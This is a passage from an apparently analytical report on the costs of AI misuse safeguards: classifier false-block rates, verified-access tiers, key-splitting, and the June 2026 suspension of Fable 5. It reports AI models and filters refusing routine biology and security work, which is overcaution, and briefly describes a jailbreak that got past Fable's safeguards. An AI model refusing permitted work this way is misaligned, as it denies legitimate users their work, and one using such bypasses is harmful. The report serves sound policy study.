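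All of these results assume query access and are averages over fixed sets of questions. They don't show what a persistent user could get by rephrasing the same question a hundred times, and Vanagas and colleagues leave that open.

### Would larger models suffer less?

Both of these models have 1.7 billion parameters, so we can't tell from them whether the damage shrinks in larger models. GRAM's small losses on general text and permitted subjects changed little in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but those tests did not separately measure fields close to virology, such as immunology.

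Results from unlearning research are mixed. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026) made models of several sizes from the same family forget invented biographies. The larger models forgot roughly as much as the smaller ones and kept more of their other abilities. This is encouraging, but removing knowledge of virology could do more damage, because a lot of medicine depends on it and almost nothing else a model knows depends on an invented person.

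Two studies of models that handle both images and text are less encouraging. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) found that a model with 13 billion weights kept its general abilities better than one with 7 billion, but erasing information from it was harder. In *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), a model with 4 billion weights kept 93.68 per cent accuracy on what it was meant to remember, while a related model with 8 billion kept only 64.03 per cent. The smaller model also forgot much less of what it was meant to forget, so its higher score does not mean that it separated the two kinds of knowledge better.

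A convincing test would remove the same share of hazardous knowledge at every model size. It would take one family of models, from a few billion weights to several hundred billion, and restrict biology, chemistry and cybersecurity separately and together. It would then measure performance in vaccine design, immunology and other closely related subjects, using thousands of questions that were not used to develop the restrictions. Recording the margin by which each model favours the correct answer would help explain the result. If the margins on permitted questions grow faster with size than the amount each restriction removes, larger models should lose fewer correct answers. If larger models store dangerous knowledge in more places, each restriction may have to remove more, and the losses could stay the same or grow.

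## How much legitimate work is blocked, delayed or excluded

Unlearning and adjustable dials make a model worse for everyone who uses the restricted version. Filters and identity checks don't change the model, but they hinder some people who want to use it. An honest user may be falsely blocked, wait weeks for approval, be ineligible, give up some privacy or pay for extra computing. Researchers have measured false blocks in several ways and extra computing in a few cases. The evidence on the other burdens is mostly rules, targets and complaints.

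### Why an accurate filter stops mostly honest people

Attackers are rare, so even an accurate filter can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. In a hypothetical example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter blocks 99 per cent of the malicious requests and 1 per cent of the legitimate ones. It therefore blocks 99 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, or about 101 legitimate for each malicious one.

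Even if the filter caught all 100 malicious requests, it would still block about 100 legitimate requests for each malicious one. Reducing the false-block rate would help much more. At a rate of 0.05 per cent, the filter would block about 500 legitimate requests, or five for each malicious one.

Small tests can't reliably measure false-block rates around 1 per cent. A filter that wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless requests has a more than one-in-three chance of making no errors in a test of 100. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) reports a false-refusal rate of 1.0 per cent for a research filter for dangerous protein requests, based on only three refusals among 300 harmless prompts. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a filter for genome-editing plans that refused none of 288 legitimate plans, and calculates an upper limit of 1.03 per cent for its false-block rate. But 280 of those plans differed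 only in the name of one gene, so the test is weak evidence of how the filter would treat the varied plans that real laboratories write.

### When blocking is worth its cost

Let *p* be the share of requests that are malicious, *r* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the false-block rate. If stopping a malicious request averts harm *H* and each false block costs *C*, the filter does more good than harm when

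*p* × *r* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*

Dividing both sides by *p* × *r* × *C* gives the break-even condition:

*H*/*C* > (1 − *p*)*f* / (*pr*)

In the example, the right-hand side is 101, so the harm averted by stopping a malicious request must be at least 101 times the loss from a false block. *H* should count only harm that the attacker could not do with another model.

The loss from each block, *C*, varies a lot. A user who rephrases the question and gets an answer a minute later loses almost nothing. If a weaker model answers instead, the loss is the difference between the two answers. A block in the middle of an overnight job might ruin the whole job. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers weigh similar factors for each kind of request, including how much it helps defenders and how often legitimate users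 make it.

Suppose verified access exempts the people who would have suffered 80 per cent of the false blocks from the filter, and 1 per cent of the malicious requests it would have caught now come from verified accounts. The filter then stops about 98 malicious requests and 2,000 legitimate ones, and the break-even ratio falls from 101 to about 20.

Verification spares honest users 7,999 false blocks in this example, but lets through about one more malicious request. If that request does more than about 8,080 times as much harm as a false block, the provider would do better to make no exceptions. The best choice therefore depends on the harm:

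| Harm averted per malicious request, compared with the cost of a false block | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Less than 20 times | No filter |
| 20 to 8,080 times | A filter, with exceptions for verified users |
| More than 8,080 times | A filter with no exceptions |

These limits leave out the time and money that verification takes. Including them would narrow the middle range from both ends. The last row may help explain why Anthropic opened verified access for cybersecurity before biology, where a single misuse could do much more harm.

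### False blocks in ordinary traffic

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters that look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper by the company's researchers, reported that an early version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations.

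*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage replacement. A check that uses very little compute monitors the model's internal activations during every exchange and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate, more accurate filter. Because the first check can't refuse anything on its own, the researchers could make it sensitive without blocking many honest users.

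This system ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The first check escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries for refusal. Some of those flags may have been correct, so at most 0.05 per cent of queries were wrongly flagged.

The rate for some users can be much higher than the average. If one query in 100 concerned biology or chemistry, and only those queries were flagged, 5 per cent of queries on these subjects would be flagged. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their internal check flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate filters did.

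Even a low rate adds up when a model works through a long task by itself. If each of *n* steps has an independent chance *f* of a false block, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a safeguard wrongly blocks 0.05 per cent of legitimate requests, and the blocks are independent, an agent has about a 5 per cent chance of being blocked at least once in a task of 100 requests and a 39 per cent chance in one of 1,000. A provider that reports only the rate per request therefore understates how often people who use agents have a task interrupted.

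### Biology and chemistry by default

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose much broader filters. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with filters that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a filter is triggered, a weaker model normally answers instead (a "fallback"). At launch, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, but that most requests about biology and chemistry would fall back to Claude Opus 4.8. Biologists and chemists would therefore usually get the weaker model's answers to questions in their field, even though people in fields such as history might never notice the filters.

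One outside test shows how broad the biology filter was. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous test from before Anthropic narrowed the filter, gave Fable 5 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the general knowledge test. The filter blocked 43 of them:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
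| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so they were not too dangerous for a model on general sale. The test used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which returned an error message for each blocked question instead of an answer from a weaker model. The sample is small and the provider can change the filter at any time, but the filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

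The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* relays complaints from users who were blocked on the first message of a conversation. Its headline is misleading because Anthropic's figure of under 5 per cent covered all triggers of the safeguards, not just greetings.

Anthropic narrowed the filter on 7 August. It acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because narrowing the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. After the launch, it rewrote the rules that define harmless biology and retrained the filter, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its own tests. People asking about laboratory results, symptoms or coursework should benefit most.

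Professional biologists gained much less. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The same post explains why these requests are hard to sort, using the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives biologists looser safeguards.

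Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cybersecurity. It said the filters would still block some harmless uses, though they produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's filters did at launch.

### A test with real research tasks

Exam questions are a poor substitute for laboratory work. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks with a concealed hazard. One routine task is a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which someone developing an antivenom might need. One hazardous task is a request for help producing an unnamed protein, and only the attached file reveals that the protein is toxic.

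The researchers, from American Wetware and LatchBio, ran each task three times on 16 combinations of a model and the software that operates it. Depending on the combination, the systems refused 7 to 74 per cent of the routine tasks and 1 to 62 per cent of the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine work more often than hazardous work. The two refusal rates were strongly correlated across combinations (0.91), which suggests that most refusals were reactions to wording.

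Most of the blocks came from the providers' filters. OpenAI's filter, for example, blocked 40 per cent of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, while the model itself refused only 4 per cent. When the researchers asked models to judge whether each task was safe, some correctly refused slightly more of the hazardous ones. But the filters blocked so many requests first that the sample is too small to show how much asking helps.

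The researchers chose routine tasks with words such as "toxin" and "pathogen" that might set off a filter, so the figures don't mean that filters block up to 74 per cent of all biology work. The researchers also say a cautious provider might reasonably refuse some of these tasks. In the other tasks, they hid the dangers where a filter that reads only the request can't find them. The test still shows that a provider can block a lot of useful work without catching many concealed hazards.

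### Security work and claims of permission

Cyber defenders have a similar problem, because they need to discuss attacks to stop them. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt was legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of them overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 per cent.

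The models refused most often when students asked for help closing off ways into a system (43.8 per cent) or analysing malware (34.3 per cent). They refused no requests for help reading logs. They refused 30.5 per cent of prompts containing words such as "exploit" and "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of other prompts.

Telling the models that the work was authorised seemed to make them more likely to refuse. They refused 21.8 per cent of prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6 per cent of those that didn't. The students who mentioned it may have been asking about more sensitive things, so the researchers removed these statements from the refused prompts and tried again. The refusal rate for the prompts that had originally mentioned authorisation fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. Attackers often claim to be security researchers, and the models may have learned to refuse more often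 when users make this claim. The result supports Wybitul's case for checking credentials instead of relying on what users say.

The study probably overstates outright refusals, because it also counts vague answers. The three models it tested are old, and it measured only their own responses, not the separate filters that now do much of the blocking.

Developers' recent documents show that blocking misuse still blocks some legitimate work. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on cybersecurity tests in Claude Code, but it also refused more harmless ones. With Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled programs, which is more often a step in an attack. This distinction is sensible, but it still blocks defenders who need to inspect a product whose manufacturer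 won't share its source code.

### Anthropic's trial of its access tiers

In October 2026, Anthropic tested how its verification programme changes what a user can do. It ran Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a set of simulated cyber operations with several stages each. The model made five attempts at each of 10 challenges under each set of safeguards, for 50 trials per set. Help Net Security reported these results:

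| Access | Trials with a block | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

Under Red Team Access, the model succeeded in 34 of 50 trials (68 per cent), and blocks caused none of the 16 failures. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a nearly identical success rate of 67.6 per cent with no safeguards. An approved penetration tester therefore seems to lose almost nothing to the filters on tasks like these.

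The test doesn't show how often the filters wrongly block defenders. Measuring that requires legitimate requests, and CyScenarioBench contains attack tasks, which the filters are supposed to stop for anyone without Red Team Access. A filter that blocked every message would also have stopped all 50 trials in the first row. The 46 blocks under Defense Access were also correct, because that tier doesn't cover simulated attacks, and Anthropic might reasonably worry more about the four trials that succeeded.

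In its instructions, Anthropic warns approved members that they may still run into blocks on permitted work, but it gives no rate. Independent researchers don't seem to have measured one either. To measure these false blocks, Anthropic would have to give the model defensive tasks, such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works, and count the interruptions in each tier.

Members' own accounts don't supply the missing figures. Escape, a security company in the programme, says that developing offensive tools is its whole platform. A default block on such work could clearly do a lot of damage to such a company. But Escape was promoting its admission to the programme, and it gave no figures for the work it had lost.

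### Waiting for approval

A defender who qualifies for access still has to wait for it. In early October, Anthropic aimed to answer every application within seven business days. By December it had set separate targets, according to Anthropic's instructions:

| Application | Target for a reply |
|---|---|
| Defense Access | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Two weeks, but currently longer because of high demand |
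| Specialized Access | None |
| Permission to serve clients | About one week |

Customers who use Mythos models through another company's cloud wait about five more business days after approval. A testing firm that applied for Red Team Access and then for permission to serve clients would wait about three weeks if Anthropic met both targets. These figures are targets, not measurements, and they don't show how long the slowest applicants wait.

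Waiting for approval uses up part of the defenders' head start. If approval takes time *w*, patching a flaw takes time *P*, and attackers get an equally good model after a lag *L*, the flaw is open to attack for *P* + *w* − *L*, or not at all if that is negative. With a four-month lag and a three-week wait, a firm that patches in two weeks still finishes long before attackers get the model. A firm that takes six months to patch is exposed for about two months and three weeks, compared with two months without the wait.

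### People who can't get in

Some people can't get access however long they wait. Anthropic doesn't accept individuals for Red Team Access, so an independent researcher can't get safeguards loosened for exploit development. Registering a company may not help, because a firm with no accreditation or public credit of its own needs two certified testers, which someone working alone can't provide.

An organisation can also be turned down for reasons it can't easily change. According to its October guidance, Anthropic considers the laws where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are understandable, but they can exclude an honest security team because of where it operates, and sending more documents won't change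 that.

Anthropic's instructions don't include the number of applicants it rejects, and even that number would leave out people who read the requirements and never applied. The nearest thing to a count of affected defenders comes from an unusual case, the US government's restriction of access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The letter shows that many experts considered the loss serious, but it doesn't measure the work they lost.

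### Giving up privacy

Users of Anthropic's most capable models also give up some privacy, even if they never trigger a filter. When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It promised not to train models on these records, to log all staff access to them, and to delete them after that period in almost all cases.

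Most members of the verification programme must also accept data retention. Anthropic had expected to offer customer-controlled storage in the autumn, but it was still not generally available in early December. A hospital or law firm that can't let an outside company keep confidential material may therefore have to choose between following its privacy rules and using the best model. Nobody seems to have counted how many organisations face this choice.

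Retention may also reduce false blocks. Anthropic says it uses the records to find them and to detect attacks spread over many requests.

### Computing and money

Running a filter takes computing power as well. The 2025 version of Constitutional Classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. Cunningham and colleagues compared four later set-ups with one another:

| Filter | Computing, relative to the older design | Traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts |
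|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on questions and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One filter that reads the question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two filters, the second used only when needed | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Internal check first, then a filter when needed | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

The newest design used the least computing, was the hardest to break, and refused less traffic than the older design. A filter has more information when it reads the question and answer together, which is probably why the second design could reduce both kinds of error. The percentages in the computing column are relative to the computing used by the older filter, not by the model. If that filter also added about 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model, the newest would add less than 1 per cent.

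Verified access need not cost more per request. Anthropic launched Mythos 5, which has some safeguards lifted, at the same price as Fable 5. For a small firm, the larger expense is probably meeting the security requirements for Red Team Access, such as company-controlled devices and background checks. A large bank probably has most of these already, but a firm with a dozen employees may have to pay for them before it knows whether Anthropic will approve it.

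## Who can unlock a model, and what happens when the switch fails

A permissive action link is a lock that stops people from arming a nuclear weapon without the right codes. The United States developed these locks after the Eisenhower administration shared nuclear weapons with NATO allies. The Kennedy administration wanted greater assurance that nobody could use those weapons without the president's consent, according to *Always/Never*, a film history from Sandia, the American laboratory that designed the locks.

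The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never otherwise. A lock helps prevent unauthorised detonation but makes authorised detonation less reliable, because the mechanism can jam and the code can arrive late. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, describes locks that need two different codes at almost the same time, so that no single person can arm the weapon. This makes misuse less likely, but the weapon can't be armed if either code is missing.

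An AI provider with a default-off control has a milder version of the same problem, because the model should work whenever an authorised user needs it and never for anyone else.

### The code that may have been all zeros

A lock does little good if everyone near it knows the code. Blair (2015), a Princeton researcher who had served on a missile launch crew, claimed that until 1977 the code for unlocking America's Minuteman missiles was 00000000 and that the crews knew it. Each underground launch centre had a panel with eight thumbwheels. According to Blair, the wheels stayed at zero throughout a launch, and a crew member only had to turn a switch beside them.

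The US Air Force denied this in a document for Congress, stating that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman missile.

Blair's evidence is fairly strong. He quotes a 1973 manual in which the wheels are at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and he found no step in the launch checklist for dialling in anything else. A 1978 checklist does have such a step. He also quotes an official history of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, saying that it planned to remove the unlock code from the launch centres and send it with the launch order instead. The words "under normal conditions" leave the Air Force some room to dispute his account, but the plan implies that the crews had the code on site, whatever its digits were.

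Even if Blair is right, his story isn't about permissive action links. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that an earlier note by Blair had confused these links with other "use control systems". The Minuteman panel was in the launch centre, not on the warhead, so we can't infer anything from its code about the locks on weapons in Europe.

Blair says the real safeguard against an unauthorised launch was the rule that two qualified people must always be present and watching each other. He says crews often slept anyway, and that the Strategic Air Command changed the panels because it wanted to officially allow sleeping on duty. An AI company could make the same mistake by keeping the unlocking key in a file that every engineer can read. According to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*, the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Strategic Command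 now supply the Minuteman III codes from outside the launch centre.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The comparison with nuclear weapons works only while the weights stay somewhere the developer controls. A thief can copy a model while the original keeps running, so the owner has no missing object to notice, as they would with a stolen warhead. The thief can then make a thousand more copies. Some nuclear weapons can disable themselves if someone tampers with the lock, but a thief who ruins one copy of a model can try again on another.

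A weapon's lock may never have to open for actual use, but a popular AI service has to admit users all day, so even a rare fault affects many of them. A launch order also determines what the weapon will be used for, whereas a user who unlocks a model can then ask for anything her access covers.

### When the checking system breaks

Suppose a hospital's security engineer has approved access to a cyber model, and the provider's identity service crashes while she is dealing with a break-in. If the control fails closed, the model stays locked and she can't use it when she most needs it. If it fails open, she can keep working, but anyone else can use the model too. Failing open also gives attackers a reason to crash the identity service.

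The provider could instead give the engineer the ordinary model, with its standard safeguards, until the identity service recovers. OpenAI made a similar choice when it began applying standard safeguards to requests that don't specify a tier. This fallback seems reasonable for most cybersecurity work, provided the ordinary model is useful for it. Keeping everything locked is easier to justify for capabilities that could help someone start a pandemic.

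The damage also depends on which part breaks. If the key service goes down, a server that has already decrypted the weights inside its enclave can keep answering requests until it has to restart. A broken identity service can affect users within minutes.

Every additional service that has to work adds to the downtime. Suppose a request needs one service to identify the user, another to look up her permissions and a third to run the model, and each works 99.9 per cent of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so a single service is down for about 9 of them. If the three fail independently, they all work at once for

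0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.997

of the time, which means about 26 hours of outage a year. The user has three times as much downtime, although no single service is unreliable.

Whether the services fail independently makes little difference to this result, because the total would be only about a minute and a half longer if the outages never overlapped. It matters a lot for backups, though. If the provider ran two copies of each service and needed only one of each, independent failures would cause about a minute and a half of outage a year. Copies that share a power supply or a software bug tend to fail together, which removes much of the benefit.

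### Taking access away

Revocation means withdrawing access that someone already has. A provider can do this quickly for a hosted model, but the speed depends on how often the service checks whether a user still has permission. Many online services grant temporary permission at sign-in to avoid repeating the full check for every request. Longer permissions let honest users keep working through outages, but they also let a removed user keep access for longer.

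Suppose the service that renews permissions is down for two hours, users need the model throughout, and their permissions expire at evenly spread times.

| How long a permission lasts | Average time locked out during the outage | Longest a removed user keeps access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| 24 hours | 5 minutes | 24 hours |

The provider could also check every request against a list of removed users. That would stop a stolen account almost at once, but it adds another service that has to work.

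Revocation hardly works once someone has readable weights or the key to a Tiered Language Model. Re-encrypting a model with a new key doesn't help if a thief already has the old file and key.

### Overrides and lost keys

An emergency override lets someone open the lock without the usual check. The hospital's engineer might call a duty officer who can give her access for six hours. Attackers will pretend to be that engineer, so the override needs its own safeguards, such as a second officer's approval, automatic expiry and a review the next morning. If staff use the override every week because the normal process is slow, the lock provides little protection.

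Losing the master key can be worse than losing a service, because in the encrypted design described earlier, the developer destroys the unencrypted weights. If the developer loses the key and its servers shut down, it has to train the model again. A spare key prevents this, but also gives thieves a second target.

Cryptographers can avoid this problem by splitting the key into shares. Suppose the key is the number 7. The owner chooses a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 4*x*, and gives three people one point each: (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19). Any two of them can draw the line and find the 7, but one person alone can't, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use arithmetic with remainders, so that one share reveals nothing about the key. If one person loses their share, the other two can still recover the key.

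### How many key holders to require

The owner can set the rule so that one, two or all three holders must take part. Suppose each holder is reachable 95 per cent of the time and has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, for instance through bribery or a stolen laptop. If these events are independent, the chance of reaching at least two holders is

3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³ ≈ 0.993

The first term is the chance of reaching exactly two, and the second is the chance of reaching all three. The chance that an attacker has compromised at least two is about 0.0003, which comes from replacing 0.95 with 0.01 and 0.05 with 0.99.

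| Holders required | Owner can open the lock | Attacker can open the lock |
|---|---|---|
| One | 99.99% | 2.97% |
| Two | 99.3% | 0.03% |
| Three | 85.7% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two holders instead of one makes compromise about 100 times less likely and reduces availability by less than one percentage point. Requiring all three makes compromise about a further 300 times less likely, but the owner then can't open the lock one time in seven. Losing a single share would also lock the model permanently.

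The risks are this small only if the holders have nothing important in common. Suppose there is also a 0.1 per cent chance of a break-in that compromises all three at once, perhaps because they work in the same office. The risk rises to about 0.13 per cent with two holders and 0.1 per cent with three, so the third holder adds very little security. Choosing people from different organisations would help more, but they might still live under the same government, which could order them all to open the lock or keep it shut.

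### How everyone lost Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government shut off two frontier models by legal order. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company received an export control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The directive required it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States.

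Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, which amounts to failing closed. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A nationality check could have let Americans keep access, but Anthropic would first have had to collect proof of citizenship from its users.

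| Date in 2026 | Access to the models |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends both for all users |
| 26 June | The government allows some organisations to use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls on both |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

Users had no access to Fable 5 for nearly 19 days, or roughly 450 hours, which is about 17 times the yearly outage in the three-service example. More reliable servers would not have restored access sooner. Users could still reach Anthropic's other, weaker models, but the security leaders' letter of protest suggests that these were not a full replacement.

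The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the cause. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported that the government acted after a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon, said it had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique got Fable to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

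If those tests are right, the suspension denied attackers very little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though it also reported that government researchers considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official gave a different reason, blaming the company's reaction to the government's concerns. Even if the official was right about Anthropic, this is worrying for users because they can't control how well their supplier gets on with the government.

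### How access came back

Mythos 5 returned first, but only for some organisations. Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026) quotes a letter of 26 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick found the safeguards good enough for "certain trusted partners". The government lifted the controls on both models four days later, but Anthropic was still working with it to restore Mythos 5 to other members of Project Glasswing, including foreign ones. The public got Fable 5 back the next day through Anthropic's own products, while customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

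When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so the dispute continued to disrupt users' work after the suspension ended.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. These promises may well improve safety, but the company made them just as it was getting its models back, so it is hard to tell how voluntary they were.

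Neither side had an agreed standard for deciding whether a jailbreak was serious enough to justify a suspension. Anthropic proposed scoring each one on four things:

- how much it adds to what an attacker can already do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people can find it

By Anthropic's description, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two and perhaps high on the third, because it essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. A shared score would at least clarify what the two sides disagreed about, though it would not settle who has the right to switch the model off.

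### A limited release for GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a preview to a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit access in this way, and that it had told the government who was taking part. Gold's report describes the partners as government-approved, which is a stronger claim, because a company can give the government a list of names without needing permission for each one.

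OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. The company said it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* quotes OpenAI's list of those affected, which included developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners in other countries. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI considered the preview the best route to a wider release within weeks and was working with the administration on a "repeatable process" for later models.

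Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI planned for the next day. That made the delay about 13 days. OpenAI's users lost less than Anthropic's did because nobody had yet built anything that depended on GPT-5.6, but the delay still shortened defenders' head start.

Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, described the two companies' experiences as a shift of power from AI companies to the government. That seems broadly right for June and July, though the government issued an order to Anthropic and only a request to OpenAI. OpenAI could in principle have refused, but two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, it had good reason to comply.

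### When the wrong people get in

Access controls can also fail by letting in unauthorized users. Some reports in 2026 alleged that people had used Mythos without permission. If they did, the right response would depend on what they obtained. Anthropic could close a stolen account or cancel a contractor's credentials, but that would not take back working exploits or copied weights.

An intrusion of this kind can also cause honest users to lose access. If the provider can't identify the account the intruder used, it may have to suspend a whole customer or everyone, as Anthropic did when it couldn't tell foreign users from Americans. Good records of who used which credentials help the provider find that account and close only that one.

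### Who may withhold a model, and who may restore it

Ten days before the suspension, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, developers can volunteer to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. They can also work with the government to choose those partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using a classified test of cyber capabilities. According to legal commentary on Mondaq, this arrangement effectively gives the government a role in deciding who gets early access.

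The order doesn't give the government a general power to block a model. Section 3(c) says that part of the order can't be read as authorising mandatory licences or approval before release. But this limits only what officials can do under that part. The government used export controls against Anthropic, so a developer that stays out of the voluntary process could still receive a directive like the one of 12 June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress may want to consider how the Anthropic suspension fits with the order's voluntary approach and how it affects companies' willingness to take part.

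The order offers little help to someone who loses access either. It creates no rights that a company or user could enforce against the government in court. It directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. That could widen access for some of the defenders that companies' own programmes tend to miss, but it doesn't give users a way to appeal a loss of access.

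Officials finished the voluntary framework by early August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*) but didn't publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, and that it was unclear who would count as a trusted partner or whether any foreign government could. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Organisations outside the process therefore can't find out how to qualify, which gives some weight to the demand for published criteria.

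The framework also covers only closed models, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. Nobody can recall published weights, so leaving open models out makes some practical sense, but it also means that a review before publication would matter more for them. In the article, Martijn Rasser of the think tank Special Competitive Studies Project complains that the United States still has no "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating the security of frontier models.

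Anthropic made a similar complaint on the night of the suspension. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law that set out a transparent and fair process for doing so. The voluntary accord that Anthropic and other companies signed in September doesn't seem to provide such a process. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines they agreed to in December, which concern outside auditors, board committees and internal controls. None of these deadlines covers how the government may suspend a model or how a company can get the suspension lifted.

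It is also unclear how far export law applies to technology that customers use remotely. In November, the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the department had previously advised that providing computing power was not subject to its export regulations, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. The rule covers chips, not models, but most people who use a hosted model also receive no hardware, software or weights, only answers. A company that challenged a future suspension might therefore ask a court whether giving a foreigner those answers counts as an export.
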